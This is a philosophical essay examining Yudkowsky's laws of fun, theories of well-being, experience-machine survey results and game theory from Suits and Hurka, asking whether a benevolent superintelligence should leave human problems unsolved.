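Yudkowsky could reply that a meditator's brain may be very busy even when the senses are quiet. In *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation*, Treves, Yang and colleagues (2025) scanned one meditator during 27 runs of jhana and identified three brain states that distinguished jhana from ordinary activities. This suggests that jhana is unusual, but not that it engages more of the brain.

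He could also reply that bliss isn't eudaimonia. That is true, but jhana isn't much like wireheading either, because it takes skill and long practice, and people who leave it can go back to their friends and work. A few hours of it a week could easily be part of a good life. Someone who never left it would be no better off than a wirehead, though the lack of sensation would be the smallest of their losses.

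### Better surroundings and new senses

A superintelligence could make life much richer for the senses by restoring forests, designing work that uses the whole body, and building simulations that people can touch and walk around in. Giving people new senses would be much harder, because the superintelligence would have to understand brains well enough to change them safely. It should solve all these problems, since leaving them unsolved would only make people's surroundings duller. A walk in the forest would be no less enjoyable if the superintelligence already knew everything about trees.

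The potato chip example gives a superintelligence a reason for restraint. If it could make any task feel wonderful, it should probably not do so for sorting paperclips, because people might never stop. But it could still work out exactly how to make the sorting irresistible and choose not to do it.

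## Whether a good life needs all four conditions

Someone who couldn't stop sorting paperclips because it felt wonderful would have a life full of sensation but without challenge, novelty or strength. That sounds like a bad life, but because it lacks three of the conditions at once, it doesn't show whether a good life needs all four.

Yudkowsky could mean any of three things. Each ingredient might be necessary, so that no life without it is worthwhile. The four together might be sufficient, so that anyone who has them all has a worthwhile life. Or each ingredient might only make a life better.

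To compare the claim that the ingredients are necessary with the claim that they contribute, score a life from 0 to 1 on challenge (c), novelty (n), strength (s) and sensory richness (r). Here are two simple ways to combine the scores into a value V for the whole life:

contributing: V = (c + n + s + r) / 4

necessary: V = c × n × s × r

A mathematician might score 0.9 each on challenge, novelty and strength, but only 0.1 on sensory richness because she hardly leaves her desk. Averaging the four scores gives 0.70, a good life with something missing, while multiplying them gives 0.07, a life barely worth having.

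Yudkowsky doesn't think the four conditions are sufficient. He ends *31 Laws of Fun* by noting that there may be other laws, and adds that he didn't cover humour, although a world without laughter would be sad. The four conditions also leave out company, which Robinson Crusoe lacked for years even though he had plenty of challenge, novelty, self-reliance and fresh air.

It is harder to tell whether he thinks they are necessary. He calls the laws "design requirements", which sounds strict. But LessWrong's page on fun theory describes many properties that "contribute to a life worth living", and a community summary, *[SEQ RERUN] 31 Laws of Fun*, calls the laws principles for writing fiction. The laws may be more necessary in fiction than in life. A commenter on Alicorn's reply to the laws pointed out that a world war is a good way to resolve an international conflict in a novel, but in reality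 months of negotiation over a boring legal document are better. The same commenter guessed that people in a real utopia would want to spend hundreds of hours watching kitten videos, which nobody does in literary utopias.

What a good world needs may also differ from what each good life in it needs. Building regulations can require every flat to have a kitchen without requiring every tenant to cook. Similarly, a good world might have to offer challenge even if some of its inhabitants could live well without it.

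### What theories of well-being imply

Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life goes for the person living it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. Many philosophers add perfectionism.

Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Bramble admits in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* that the view has relatively few supporters today, but he defends it by arguing that nothing can benefit or harm you unless it affects your experience. If he is right, challenge is valuable only when it is enjoyable or leads to something enjoyable, and none of the four conditions is necessary, because a wirehead could have an excellent life without any of them.

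According to desire theories, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want, or what you would want if you were well informed. The four conditions then matter for the people who want them, in whatever amounts they want. For example, a musician who wants to play the flute but not to carve one loses nothing if someone hands her a flute.

Objective-list theorists think some things are good for you whether or not you want or enjoy them. Their lists often include knowledge, achievement, friendship and pleasure. Challenge fits under achievement, novelty under knowledge, and strength under achievement or autonomy. Sensory richness is harder to place unless the list includes aesthetic experience. But a good life may not need every item on the list, since someone with few achievements but devoted friends may still have a very good life.

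Perfectionism, which goes back to Aristotle, comes closest to making the four conditions necessary. Perfectionists think a good life consists of developing and using the capacities central to being human, such as reason and physical skill. A life of idle bliss would leave these capacities unused.

But perfectionism doesn't fit Yudkowsky's other views very well. He expects people to redesign their minds, and a programmer who acquired a new sense for perceiving code would leave part of human nature behind. He also distinguishes human nature, which is what we are, from "humane nature", which is what we wish we were. So his view seems closest to a desire theory that counts what people would want after thinking it over.

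### Arguing from one's own wishes

Yudkowsky's dislike of becoming a happy blob, like his horror at Peer's table legs, is a reason only for people who share it. But because human minds have a lot in common, what one person wants is some evidence of what others want. That evidence is stronger when the person describes a life in detail and many readers agree that they wouldn't want it, and weaker when readers disagree, as they do about the ninth law, which recommends that improvements come as pleasant surprises.

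Yudkowsky supported that law by comparing two worlds. In one, people openly discuss the abilities that come with age. In the other, older people refuse to talk about some of them, so younger people have to wait to find out. The second world seemed more alive to him, and imagining it strengthened his will to live. One of Alicorn's commenters preferred the first because life contains enough surprises without anyone adding artificial ones. Another was surprised that anybody would prefer the second even slightly.

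Alicorn's entire response to the ninth law is a scream in capital letters. She once stopped a television programme halfway through and left the room to look up a spoiler, because the friend showing it to her couldn't bring herself to reveal it. She likes finding unexpected blueberries at a farmers' market, but would rather have expected them.

She also questions the law that life should keep improving, since she would be happy with a life that stayed equally awesome forever. She wants a home designed for her to thrive in, and doubts that it would look much like the savannah where her ancestors struggled to survive. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had only compared the savannah with a windowless office. She answered that offices have air conditioning, so she wasn't sure she would prefer the savannah.

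She doesn't propose a better list, because she doubts any list would suit everyone. If people had to live under a set of laws forever, anyone the laws didn't suit would have to choose between having their mind altered and living in a world that felt wrong. Unless somebody deceived them, they would also know that their disappointment was somebody's fault.

One commenter told Alicorn that she was an anomaly. Another made what seems to me the better point

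People who are unusual in some way aren't particularly rare, and any of the laws might horrify somebody. As a rough calculation, suppose each law suits a share p of people, independently of the others. Then k laws all suit a share p^k. With p = 0.95, all 31 laws together suit about 20% of people, and even the four ingredients together suit only about 81%. People who like one law are probably more likely to like the others, which would raise these figures, but never above 95%.

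Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that Yudkowsky never meant the laws as rules for an AI to enforce. Nesov thinks the laws train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and that designers should give an AI a way to work out what the rules ought to be. This answers the worry about enforcement well, but it also means the AI might conclude that some people don't need all four conditions.

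Alicorn does want to do things, as long as she can choose them. One of her commenters was more sympathetic to passive pleasure. The commenter disliked the torment of the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but thought "Awesome! Can't wait" about the upper castes' drugged, secure and lavishly entertained lives. The commenter would also enter an experience machine without much hesitation if it were sure to work.

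Another commenter asked this reader to imagine being Abraham Lincoln, who could free the slaves through a deadly war or enter the machine and free simulated slaves without bloodshed. Entering the machine would not achieve what Lincoln wanted. A third commenter replied that most people aren't Lincoln and don't much care whether they affect anyone outside their social circle. The example shows that some goals can only be achieved in the real world, but it doesn't show that a person without such goals would live badly in the machine.

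### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and have whatever experiences you chose in advance, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, you think it is all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and many philosophers have taken this as a decisive objection to hedonism.

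The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about living in reality, and the simplest explanation may be that reality is good for them in itself. The argument isn't a proof. Most people also value wealth, but it doesn't follow that people who don't value it are making a mistake.

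The machine could make you feel that you were winning hard races, making discoveries and growing stronger, with the wind on your face. So refusing it suggests that you want these things to be real, but doesn't show whether you could do without them altogether.

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students preferred reality to Nozick's machine. But about a third of those who chose reality seemed to ignore part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

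The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were mainly reluctant to leave the life they knew, so in experiments published in 2010 he reversed the scenario. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to your door, says your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. He told some students nothing about their real lives, others that they were really prisoners, and others that they were really rich artists in Monaco.

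Reversing the scenario makes the machine the familiar option, so it may only reverse the bias. Weijers tried to avoid this by asking students about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. The students had to say which life would be best for him from now on. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) asked people online about Boris too, but told them he would be equally happy either way.

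*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) also reports a test of whether relationships explain people's choices. Some Americans chose whether to enter an updated machine. Others made the same choice after being told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again.

| Study | Choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
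| Weijers, 2013 | Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine for an undescribed life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine to be a rich artist | 24 | 50% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | Leave the machine to be a prisoner | 24 | 13% |
| Weijers, 2013 | Boris, much happier in the machine | About 80 | 45% |
| Rowland, 2017 | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
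| Weijers, 2018 | Enter the updated machine or stay in reality | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | The same, after family and friends have entered | 101 | 32% |

The 13% figure exaggerates the effect of reversing the scenario, because almost anyone would want to avoid prison. The version with an undescribed life is a fairer comparison with Nozick's, and the share choosing reality in it, 54%, is still 30 points lower than in his. But De Brigard and Weijers surveyed different students, and with only 24 people in a group, the 54% could easily be wrong by 20 points in either direction.

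The two versions of Boris's choice are more useful for deciding whether a good life requires reality or is only improved by it. Nine in ten people chose reality for Boris when he would lose nothing by it, but more than half chose the machine when reality meant losing a lot of enjoyment. Rowland suggests that many people think reality is good for us but that enough pleasure can outweigh it. They seem to be adding up the goods in a life, as in the first formula above, rather than multiplying them.

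The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. This probably made little difference, because Rowland asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it didn't matter which life Boris picked. A more serious problem is that choosing reality didn't require giving anything up. Someone who thought reality might matter very slightly would choose it, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how much people value it.

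The 2018 results suggest much of reality's appeal comes from the people in it. Once family and friends had gone, the share who would stay fell from 58% to 32%, even though Weijers had told everyone to ignore how their choice would affect others. None of the four ingredients is about other people, so someone who had all four might still lack what matters most to them.

These experiments provide little evidence about passive bliss. In the machine, Boris would still feel that he was striving for goals and facing tough situations. In another study, by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29% to 53% when a pill replaced the machine. But someone who took the pill would stay in the real world and could still climb mountains or learn Greek. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, gives the example of people who find meaning in Second Life, an online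 virtual world, but they are active there too. Nobody in these studies had to choose between an active life and a life that was idle and felt that way.

### Lottery winners, pensioners and the unemployed

Some people, such as lottery winners, already live with less need to do things. Lottery winners are useful to study because luck decides who wins. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared those who had the same chances of winning but won different amounts, or nothing.

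Each $100,000 won raised overall life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect didn't seem to fade over the years. The same amount raised winners' satisfaction with their finances by 0.067 standard deviations. The effects on happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were too small to distinguish from zero.

The mental health result is relevant to fun theory. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the questions covered feeling important and being able to solve everyday problems, as well as anxiety and sleep. If unearned money made people feel useless, winners should have scored lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per $100,000, so any harm from prizes of this size was probably small.

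But the winners hadn't become idle. Earlier research on Swedish winners found that they cut their work only modestly, and most prizes were too small to live on. A prize of $400,000, spread over the 29 years a typical player had left if they lived to 80, comes to about $13,800 a year, while the median household income in the sample was $47,000. Only eight prizes exceeded $1 million. A lottery prize is flat help, since winners keep it whatever they do. These results suggest that a moderate amount of flat help does people no harm, but they don't cover cases like the child with a hundred million dollars.

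Retirement takes away more of what people have to do, but researchers disagree about its effects. Poor health makes some people retire, so simply comparing pensioners with workers would be misleading. Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018), in *Does retirement improve health and life satisfaction?*, dealt with this by using the rules that determine when Americans can draw their pensions. They found that retirement improved both health and life satisfaction. Heller-Sahlgren (2017), in *Retirement blues*, used state pension ages in ten European countries and found no short-term effect on mental health but a large negative one later. So it isn't clear whether people need a job to live well in old age.

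Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people were about half a standard deviation more distressed than people with jobs (d = 0.51), and 34% of them had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. Some of the difference may be because distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs. Unemployed people also lose income and status, so the figures don't isolate the effect of having nothing to do.

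Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, used German survey data to follow people who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their life satisfaction rose substantially when they retired, even though they had no job before or after. Hetschko and colleagues argue that it rose because nobody expects a pensioner to work. If so, part of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet other people's expectations, and that part would disappear in a world where nobody had a job.

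Lottery winners, pensioners and unemployed people can still find challenges, such as learning chess, and other people still need them. A pensioner might look after grandchildren while their parents work, and a lottery winner might help friends move house. A superintelligence could do those things too, so that people were no longer needed, which is closer to the loss Lederman dreads. Evidence about people who no longer need to earn money can't show how they would feel if nobody needed them for anything.

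### How much to assume

The claim that everyone needs all four conditions for a good life is too strong. Of the four theories of well-being, only perfectionism comes close to supporting it, and Yudkowsky's own reactions can't establish it because people differ too much. It is much more plausible that some challenge, novelty, strength and sensory richness make most people's lives better, in amounts that vary from person to person.

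The weaker premise is enough to condemn a world that offered none of the four conditions, because most people would live worse there than they could have. But it doesn't justify making Alicorn whittle a flute, or keeping the admirer of *Brave New World* out of the machine for their own good. A superintelligence that accepted this premise would have to make sure that people could find all four conditions, but it could let them decide how much of each they wanted.

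## The argument from the four conditions to restraint, premise by premise

The argument for restraint is that if people live better with challenge, novelty, strength and sensory richness, a superintelligence is obliged to leave them some problems to solve. Yudkowsky never quite draws that conclusion, and some of what he writes goes against it.

### What Yudkowsky concludes

Yudkowsky's clearest example is cancer. Suppose you have spent twenty years looking for a cure, learning new skills and making friends and allies along the way, and an alien superintelligence then offers you one for thirty dollars. He says you should "shut up and take it", because even one patient's suffering outweighs any fun you might have had in finishing the job. He thinks curing cancer is worthwhile for people to attempt now, but he doesn't expect galactic civilisations to still be working on it.

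The example is about accepting a cure, but it seems to apply equally to offering one. If you should take the cure however much you would have enjoyed finding it, then a superintelligence would be making a terrible mistake by withholding it for the sake of your enjoyment. The researcher does lose her project when the cure arrives, but fun theory implies only that she needs a new one, not that she should have kept the old one.

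Yudkowsky is less definite about problems that hurt nobody. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the debate with Robin Hanson, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf. The beneficial superintelligence he imagines would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and vanish when nobody needed it. It would then solve no more problems, so this comes fairly close to the strong claim. But he immediately adds that he is "barred from programming" any such preference into an AI.

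Yudkowsky doesn't think programmers should give an AI their own opinions about the good life. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the AI should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act on the wishes they would broadly share. Anything else the programmers built in would be a guess, and a wrong guess might be hard to remove. Hanson objected that a preference for this procedure is still Yudkowsky's own preference. Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to split a pie equally isn't on the same moral level as someone who grabs the whole pie. Whichever of them is right, an AI built this way might hold back much more or much less than Yudkowsky would like.

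In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid", but not to do humanity's work or decide humanity's future. This may be the nearest he comes to the strong claim. He also thinks the AI would hurt people by arguing with them, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies.

But an AI can't act on what people would want after long reflection unless it can predict roughly where that reflection would lead. It would therefore have approximate answers to some of the deepest questions people ask, and it would withhold them. So Yudkowsky's own proposal seems to require the AI to solve, at least roughly, some of the problems he wants people to work out for themselves.

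Yudkowsky compares the stable rules he suggests in *Free to Optimize* to gravity. People know that gravity has no exceptions, so they study it and use what they learn instead of praying to it to ignore their aeroplanes. He says only that giving people such rules "may or may not be the best way of helping". One reader doubted that the improved rules could stay simple, and it is hard to see how a rule against fatal accidents, for example, could work without something intelligent to apply it. The proposal doesn't require the superintelligence to leave everything unsolved at the start. Ageing is one of the existing rules Yudkowsky would change, and doing that safely would require solving many problems in biology first.

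### Keeping off the playing field

Yudkowsky's complaint about the Minds, the superintelligences that run Banks's Culture, sounds more like a demand for restraint. In *Amputation of Destiny* (29 December 2008), he writes that the Minds don't need the humans, yet "the humans need to be needed". The citizens justify their comfortable lives by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky doesn't think this can give life lasting meaning, because they will eventually run out of people to rescue and the Minds could do the rescuing better and faster. He also doesn't want the Minds to hand out "cute little roles" so that people feel useful.

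He offers the same two remedies as in law 14: give people different emotions, or keep the superintelligences "off the local playing field". The first wouldn't require anyone to leave a problem unsolved. The second needn't either, because a superintelligence could stay out of people's affairs and still know exactly how it would have handled them.

Yudkowsky's other example is Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Aslan defeats the White Witch, and the four children who are supposed to be the heroes are "just along for the ride". They would have mattered more if Aslan had stayed away, even if he had privately worked out how to win. But Aslan had been away for a hundred years while the Witch imposed endless winter and tyranny on Narnia, which Yudkowsky calls "kind of an awful thing to do". A novelist can solve the problem by leaving Aslan out of the book. A benevolent superintelligence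 that already exists would have to choose between overshadowing the children and letting the Narnians freeze, and it should save the Narnians by the standard Yudkowsky applies to cancer.

Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine having the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to take over as main character, and he expects them to prefer this to life with the Minds. That preference is about who else exists, so someone could share it and still have no objection to a machine that knew all the answers, provided it wasn't a person and didn't interfere. Yudkowsky wants to build that kind of superintelligence first.

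### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky doesn't set out an argument for the strong claim, but it is easy to construct one from fun theory:

1. A good life needs challenge, novelty, strength and sensory richness.
2. People can have these only if there are open problems.
3. A superintelligence that solved every problem it could would leave no open problems.
4. A benevolent superintelligence wants people to have good lives.
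5. Therefore, a benevolent superintelligence must leave unsolved some problems that it could solve.

The claim that most people live better with some of each ingredient is more plausible, but it supports a weaker conclusion. A superintelligence would then have a reason to leave problems unsolved, though other reasons might outweigh it.

Some of those other reasons come from benevolence, because someone who wants people to have good lives also wants them not to suffer. So the argument covers, at most, problems that do little harm while unsolved. That excludes cancer and probably most of the problems people now consider important, but it leaves many others, including pure mathematics, the history of lost languages and the best way to play chess.

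It is also doubtful that a superintelligence could run out of problems by solving them, because new ones keep arising and some can't be solved in advance. Nobody can write the speech for your daughter's wedding before she has met anyone. *31 Laws of Fun* ends by advising novelists that characters will never find life boringly easy as long as they can make things difficult for each other, which seems true of real life as well. This doesn't refute the argument, though, because a superintelligence could deal with each new problem as it arose, for example by having the speech ready an hour after the engagement.

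The more serious trouble is that the argument uses "open" in two senses, and if we keep to either one, at least one premise looks false. If an open problem is one that nobody has solved, a superintelligence that solved everything would leave none. But people don't generally need problems of that kind, since a child can learn a great deal from a Rubik's Cube that millions of others have solved. If an open problem is one that you haven't solved yet, people may well need open problems, but a superintelligence could solve everything and still leave you with plenty.

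### Everyone has a problem, but no problem is left

A little logic makes the gap easier to see. Write W(h, p) if problem p is worth human h's while, and S(x, p) if x has solved p, where x can be any human or the superintelligence. "Everyone has some worthwhile problem left to work on" becomes

∀h ∃p [W(h, p) ∧ ¬S(h, p)]

and "some problem is solved by no one" becomes

∃p ∀x ¬S(x, p)

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some". The formula about worthwhile work requires that each person have a problem they haven't solved. The problem can differ from person to person, and others may have solved it. The other formula requires a single problem that nobody, including the superintelligence, has solved.

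Suppose there are only two humans and two problems, and both humans would enjoy both problems:

| | Crossword | Rubik's Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Solved | Not solved |
| Ben | Not solved | Solved |
| Superintelligence | Solved | Solved |

Ann still has the cube to work on and Ben still has the crossword, so everyone has something left. But Ben has solved the cube and Ann has solved the crossword, so each problem has been solved by someone, even without counting the superintelligence. It doesn't follow that some problem is unsolved by everyone, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that one woman is everyone's mother.

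The implication fails in the other direction too. A superintelligence could leave thousands of problems unsolved and still leave people nothing to do, if those problems were all too hard or too dull for them. For example, it might not work out the Busy Beaver number for 748-state machines, whose value people can't prove from the standard axioms anyway, but solve every crossword that people would have enjoyed. This would satisfy the strong claim but not the weak one. Someone who wants people to have worthwhile activity should therefore check for it directly rather than count the problems left unsolved.

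One extra premise would make the argument work: that a problem is worth a person's while only if nobody else has solved it. In symbols, for every human h and problem p,

W(h, p) → ∀x ≠ h, ¬S(x, p)

If this premise were true, Ann's worthwhile problem would have to be one that neither Ben nor the superintelligence had solved. But it is false as a general rule. It would make schools pointless, for example, because teachers nearly always know the answers to the problems they set. The premise might still be true of a few activities, and the strong claim depends on whether any of those matter enough.

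### Four ways to hold back

The strong claim also conflates several things a superintelligence could do. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky describes Fred, who wants a diamond. It is in box B, but Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. A helper who knows where the diamond is could advise him to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, or quietly move the diamond into A. The helper could also let Fred make his own mistake, "to teach Fred care in choosing future boxes".

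In every one of these cases, the helper has already found the diamond. Yudkowsky's list is about what to do with an answer, but a helper could also avoid finding it. There are at least four ways to hold back:

- **Not solving:** the helper never looks in the boxes.
- **Solving but not telling:** the helper looks, says nothing and lets Fred choose.
- **Telling but not imposing:** the helper says that the diamond is in B, and lets Fred have A if he insists.
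- **Solving only what is asked:** the helper looks in the boxes if Fred asks where the diamond is.

By contrast, a helper with a flamethrower has settled the matter for Fred. Yudkowsky mentions a more sinister version in the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, where robots keep people safe from pain and distress but don't care about their liberty. A superintelligence could avoid becoming like them by holding back in any of these four ways, only one of which leaves the problem unsolved.

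Leaving problems unsolved is also risky. A superintelligence that stayed out of some branch of chemistry so that chemists could enjoy exploring it wouldn't know whether they were about to find a poison or miss a cure. It might be able to judge that a field was probably harmless without solving its problems, and for some parts of mathematics that could be good enough. But often the only way to learn that a problem is safe to leave alone is to solve it, or most of it. The superintelligence could instead solve the problem, keep the answer to itself, and interrupt the chemists only if it mattered.

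Telling people an answer respects their right to ignore it, but it can still take something away. Fred can refuse box B, but he can't go back to wondering where the diamond is. In *Harmful Options*, the post behind law 17's warning about shortcuts, Yudkowsky imagines a computer game in which an easy corridor runs past all the enemies and gives the player everything they could have earned the hard way. The player never takes it, but can always see it out of the corner of their eye. He also imagines a devil who makes someone miserable just by offering wishes they never accept.

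He connects this with psychological research suggesting that people are less satisfied when they have more options. A reader later pointed to economist Tyler Cowen's summary of newer research, which suggested no significant effect. That finding matters less here because the corridor is only one option, and its problem is that it leads to the same place as the player's hard work. Another reader described something similar in Skyrim, a role-playing game that lets players lower the difficulty at any time. This player felt tempted to do so after every difficult battle but still found the game more satisfying on a hard setting, so for at least one person, having a shortcut available didn't ruin the challenge.

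A superintelligence that solved only the problems people asked it to solve could still leave them no stronger, even if they seemed to be in charge. The Culture already works a bit like this. As Yudkowsky describes it, people who want something ask a Mind how to get it, and the Mind helpfully provides it when it could have told them to work it out for themselves.

Restraint is also difficult because people don't all ask for the same things. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* pointed out that if people could upgrade their own minds, at least one of six billion would want to do it immediately, however slowly everyone else preferred to go. Similarly, one impatient person could ask a superintelligence for proofs of every famous conjecture, then publish them all within days. The superintelligence could reduce the damage by asking that person to keep the proofs private, but it would then rely on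 people not telling each other, as well as on its own silence.

### What each ingredient needs

The four conditions require different things from a superintelligence. The table compares them, using the short versions in *31 Laws of Fun* with the qualifications that the evidence suggests.

| Ingredient | What a person needs | Must nobody have solved the problem? | What a superintelligence should avoid |
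|---|---|---|---|
| High challenge | A task near the limit of their ability, in which their own effort counts | No | Doing the task for them, or keeping a shortcut in view |
| Complex novelty | Something worth learning that they don't know yet | No | Telling them before they want to know |
| Living by one's own strength | Results that depend on what they do and, for those who care, tools they understand | No | Making up every shortfall |
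| Sensory richness | Surroundings that engage their body and the senses they have | No | Making pointless tasks irresistible |

Challenge often doesn't involve an unanswered question. Everybody knows how to get to the end of a marathon, and a superintelligence could probably calculate the ideal training plan and pace for each runner without spoiling the race, because the runners would still have to run it. A machine that carried them would remove the challenge.

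Novelty depends on what a person knows, and a superintelligence affects it only by telling them things. It might also have to be careful about hints, because knowing that a proof exists and is four lines long helps a person work out where to look.

Sensory richness hardly needs problems of any kind. You can enjoy a swim in a cold lake without solving anything, so the claim that all four ingredients require open problems is false for this one, whichever meaning of "open" we use.

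Of the ingredients, strength comes closest to supporting the strong claim, because it concerns what other agents do and not only what they know. If a superintelligence had already brought about every result people cared about, nothing they did would make any difference, as in the case of help that tops everyone up to a million dollars. So it seems the superintelligence would have to leave some things undone.

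A superintelligence can leave things undone for one person without leaving anyone in need. Suppose a woman wants to grow tomatoes. A superintelligence could know everything about soil and keep every pantry in the country full without reducing her control over her garden, as long as it left her plants alone. If she waters them, she gets tomatoes she wouldn't otherwise have had, in addition to those in her pantry. The superintelligence has still ended hunger, and the only thing it hasn't provided is a crop she grew herself, which it couldn't have provided anyway.

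### Needed tasks and first discoveries

The gardener might not be satisfied with this. Her grandmother grew tomatoes because the family would have gone without them, whereas hers are a pleasant extra. A task is needed if its result matters and won't come about unless the person does it. If the superintelligence supplies the family's food, feeding the family is no longer a needed task for anyone.

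Here the missing premise is true by definition, because once someone else has done a task, you are no longer needed to do it. Someone who thinks a good life has to include needed tasks can therefore validly infer the strong claim, that the superintelligence would have to leave undone some things that mattered and that it could have done. Yudkowsky's remark that humans need to be needed suggests some sympathy for this, but his view about cancer shows how much harm it could involve, since somebody usually suffers when a task that matters goes undone. It is also unclear whether people would still feel needed if they knew that the superintelligence had left the task undone for their benefit.

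The other argument is about discovery. Only one mind can be the first to prove a conjecture. If being first is what makes the work worthwhile, a mathematician loses that chance once the superintelligence finds a proof, even if it spares her feelings by keeping the proof secret. The superintelligence would therefore have to leave the conjecture unproved. In one way, discovery supports the strong claim better than needed tasks do, because an unproved conjecture in pure mathematics usually harms nobody.

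But the four conditions don't include being needed or being first. The gardener could have challenge, novelty, strength and sensory experience even with plenty of food, and the mathematician could learn just as much from a proof that was new only to her. Anyone who defends the strong claim on either basis has to show that people need something beyond the four conditions, and need it badly enough to justify what everyone else would lose.

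## Games and other chosen obstacles

Games give people something difficult to do when nothing needs doing, and many of them, like the marathon, don't depend on any problem staying unsolved. If games can provide all four of fun theory's ingredients, people don't need open problems to have them, which removes a premise that the argument for restraint needs. But a life of games might not be good enough, especially if machines could also provide whatever people hoped to get from playing.

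### What counts as a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits famously defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" in *The Grasshopper* (1978). The book is a comic dialogue about Aesop's grasshopper, who plays all summer and starves in the winter, and Suits takes the grasshopper's side.

Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good* (2006), wrote contrasting essays on why games are valuable, and Hurka begins his with the longer version of Suits's definition. Every game has a goal that you could describe to someone who had never heard of the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or standing on top of a mountain. Its rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching that goal, so golfers can't carry the ball to the hole and mountaineers can't take a helicopter. And the players accept the rules willingly, because without them there would be no game. (Suits calls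 these the prelusory goal, the constitutive rules and the lusory attitude.)

The players' attitude separates a game from a chore. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing. If someone gave him a combine harvester and he left it in the barn because he enjoyed using a scythe, he would be playing, even if his movements were the same. So a superintelligence that offered to do everything would turn farming, carpentry and science into games for anyone who kept doing them.

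The definition doesn't cover everything we call a game. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, points out that some role-playing games are pure make-believe and have no obstacles. But fun theory needs hard games, and the definition fits those well.

Suits also claimed that playing games is the ideal of human existence. In his utopia, people can order a house by telepathy, and one character builds houses by hand only because carpentry takes more skill. Suits bases his claim on the idea that people there would mainly play games, since they wouldn't need to do anything. But the fact that people spend most of their time on an activity doesn't make it the best thing in life. Hurka rejects the claim too, and argues only that playing games is one good thing among several.

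### Why winning something trivial might matter

Hurka thinks difficult activities are good in themselves. Tying your shoelaces isn't usually an achievement, whereas building up a successful business is, and the main difference is how hard they are. He measures one kind of difficulty by counting how many smaller goals you have to reach on the way to a bigger one:

value of a goal = 1 + number of other goals achieved as means to it

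In the model, a pyramid of seven goals has one at the top, two below it, and two more below each of those. The top goal is worth 7, the middle ones 3 each and the bottom ones 1 each, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7. Someone who reached the top goal by pressing a button would score 1, so a screen that reads "YOU WIN" is worth little on its own. Someone who achieved the six lower goals but just missed the top one would score 10.

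Hurka admits that the model doesn't cover brute strength. It can't explain why we admire weightlifters more than champion pie-eaters, and he wonders whether the only reason is that weightlifting is older.

He adds that it is good to love a good thing for what makes it good. An amateur who accepts the rules of golf because they make the game hard therefore gets something that a professional who plays only for money doesn't. Games are unusually pure examples of process value. Whether a ball is in a hole hardly matters in itself, so the value of golf must lie almost entirely in how the ball gets there.

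In the other half of the paper, Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, rather than achievement. According to *Games and the Good Life*, which criticises both halves, he thinks an achievement in a game is valuable only if playing the game is independently good in some way. This seems right about someone who masters a game they hate. They have done something difficult, but it is hard to see why a superintelligence should arrange more achievements of that kind.

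Nguyen's account better explains why people try so hard to win games that don't matter. An achievement player plays to win, while a striving player takes up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen once took up racquetball with his wife and had no lasting wish to beat her, but neither would have enjoyed the game without trying to win. He imagines that they are evenly matched and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. An achievement player should accept, but Nguyen thinks it would be reasonable to refuse because the lessons would spoil a good match.

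He also describes "stupid games", which are fun only if you try to win but are most fun when you fail. In one, everybody stumbles around with a paper bag on their head, trying to pull off other people's bags. The winner is the last person still wearing one, and everyone else enjoys watching how long they take to realise they have won.

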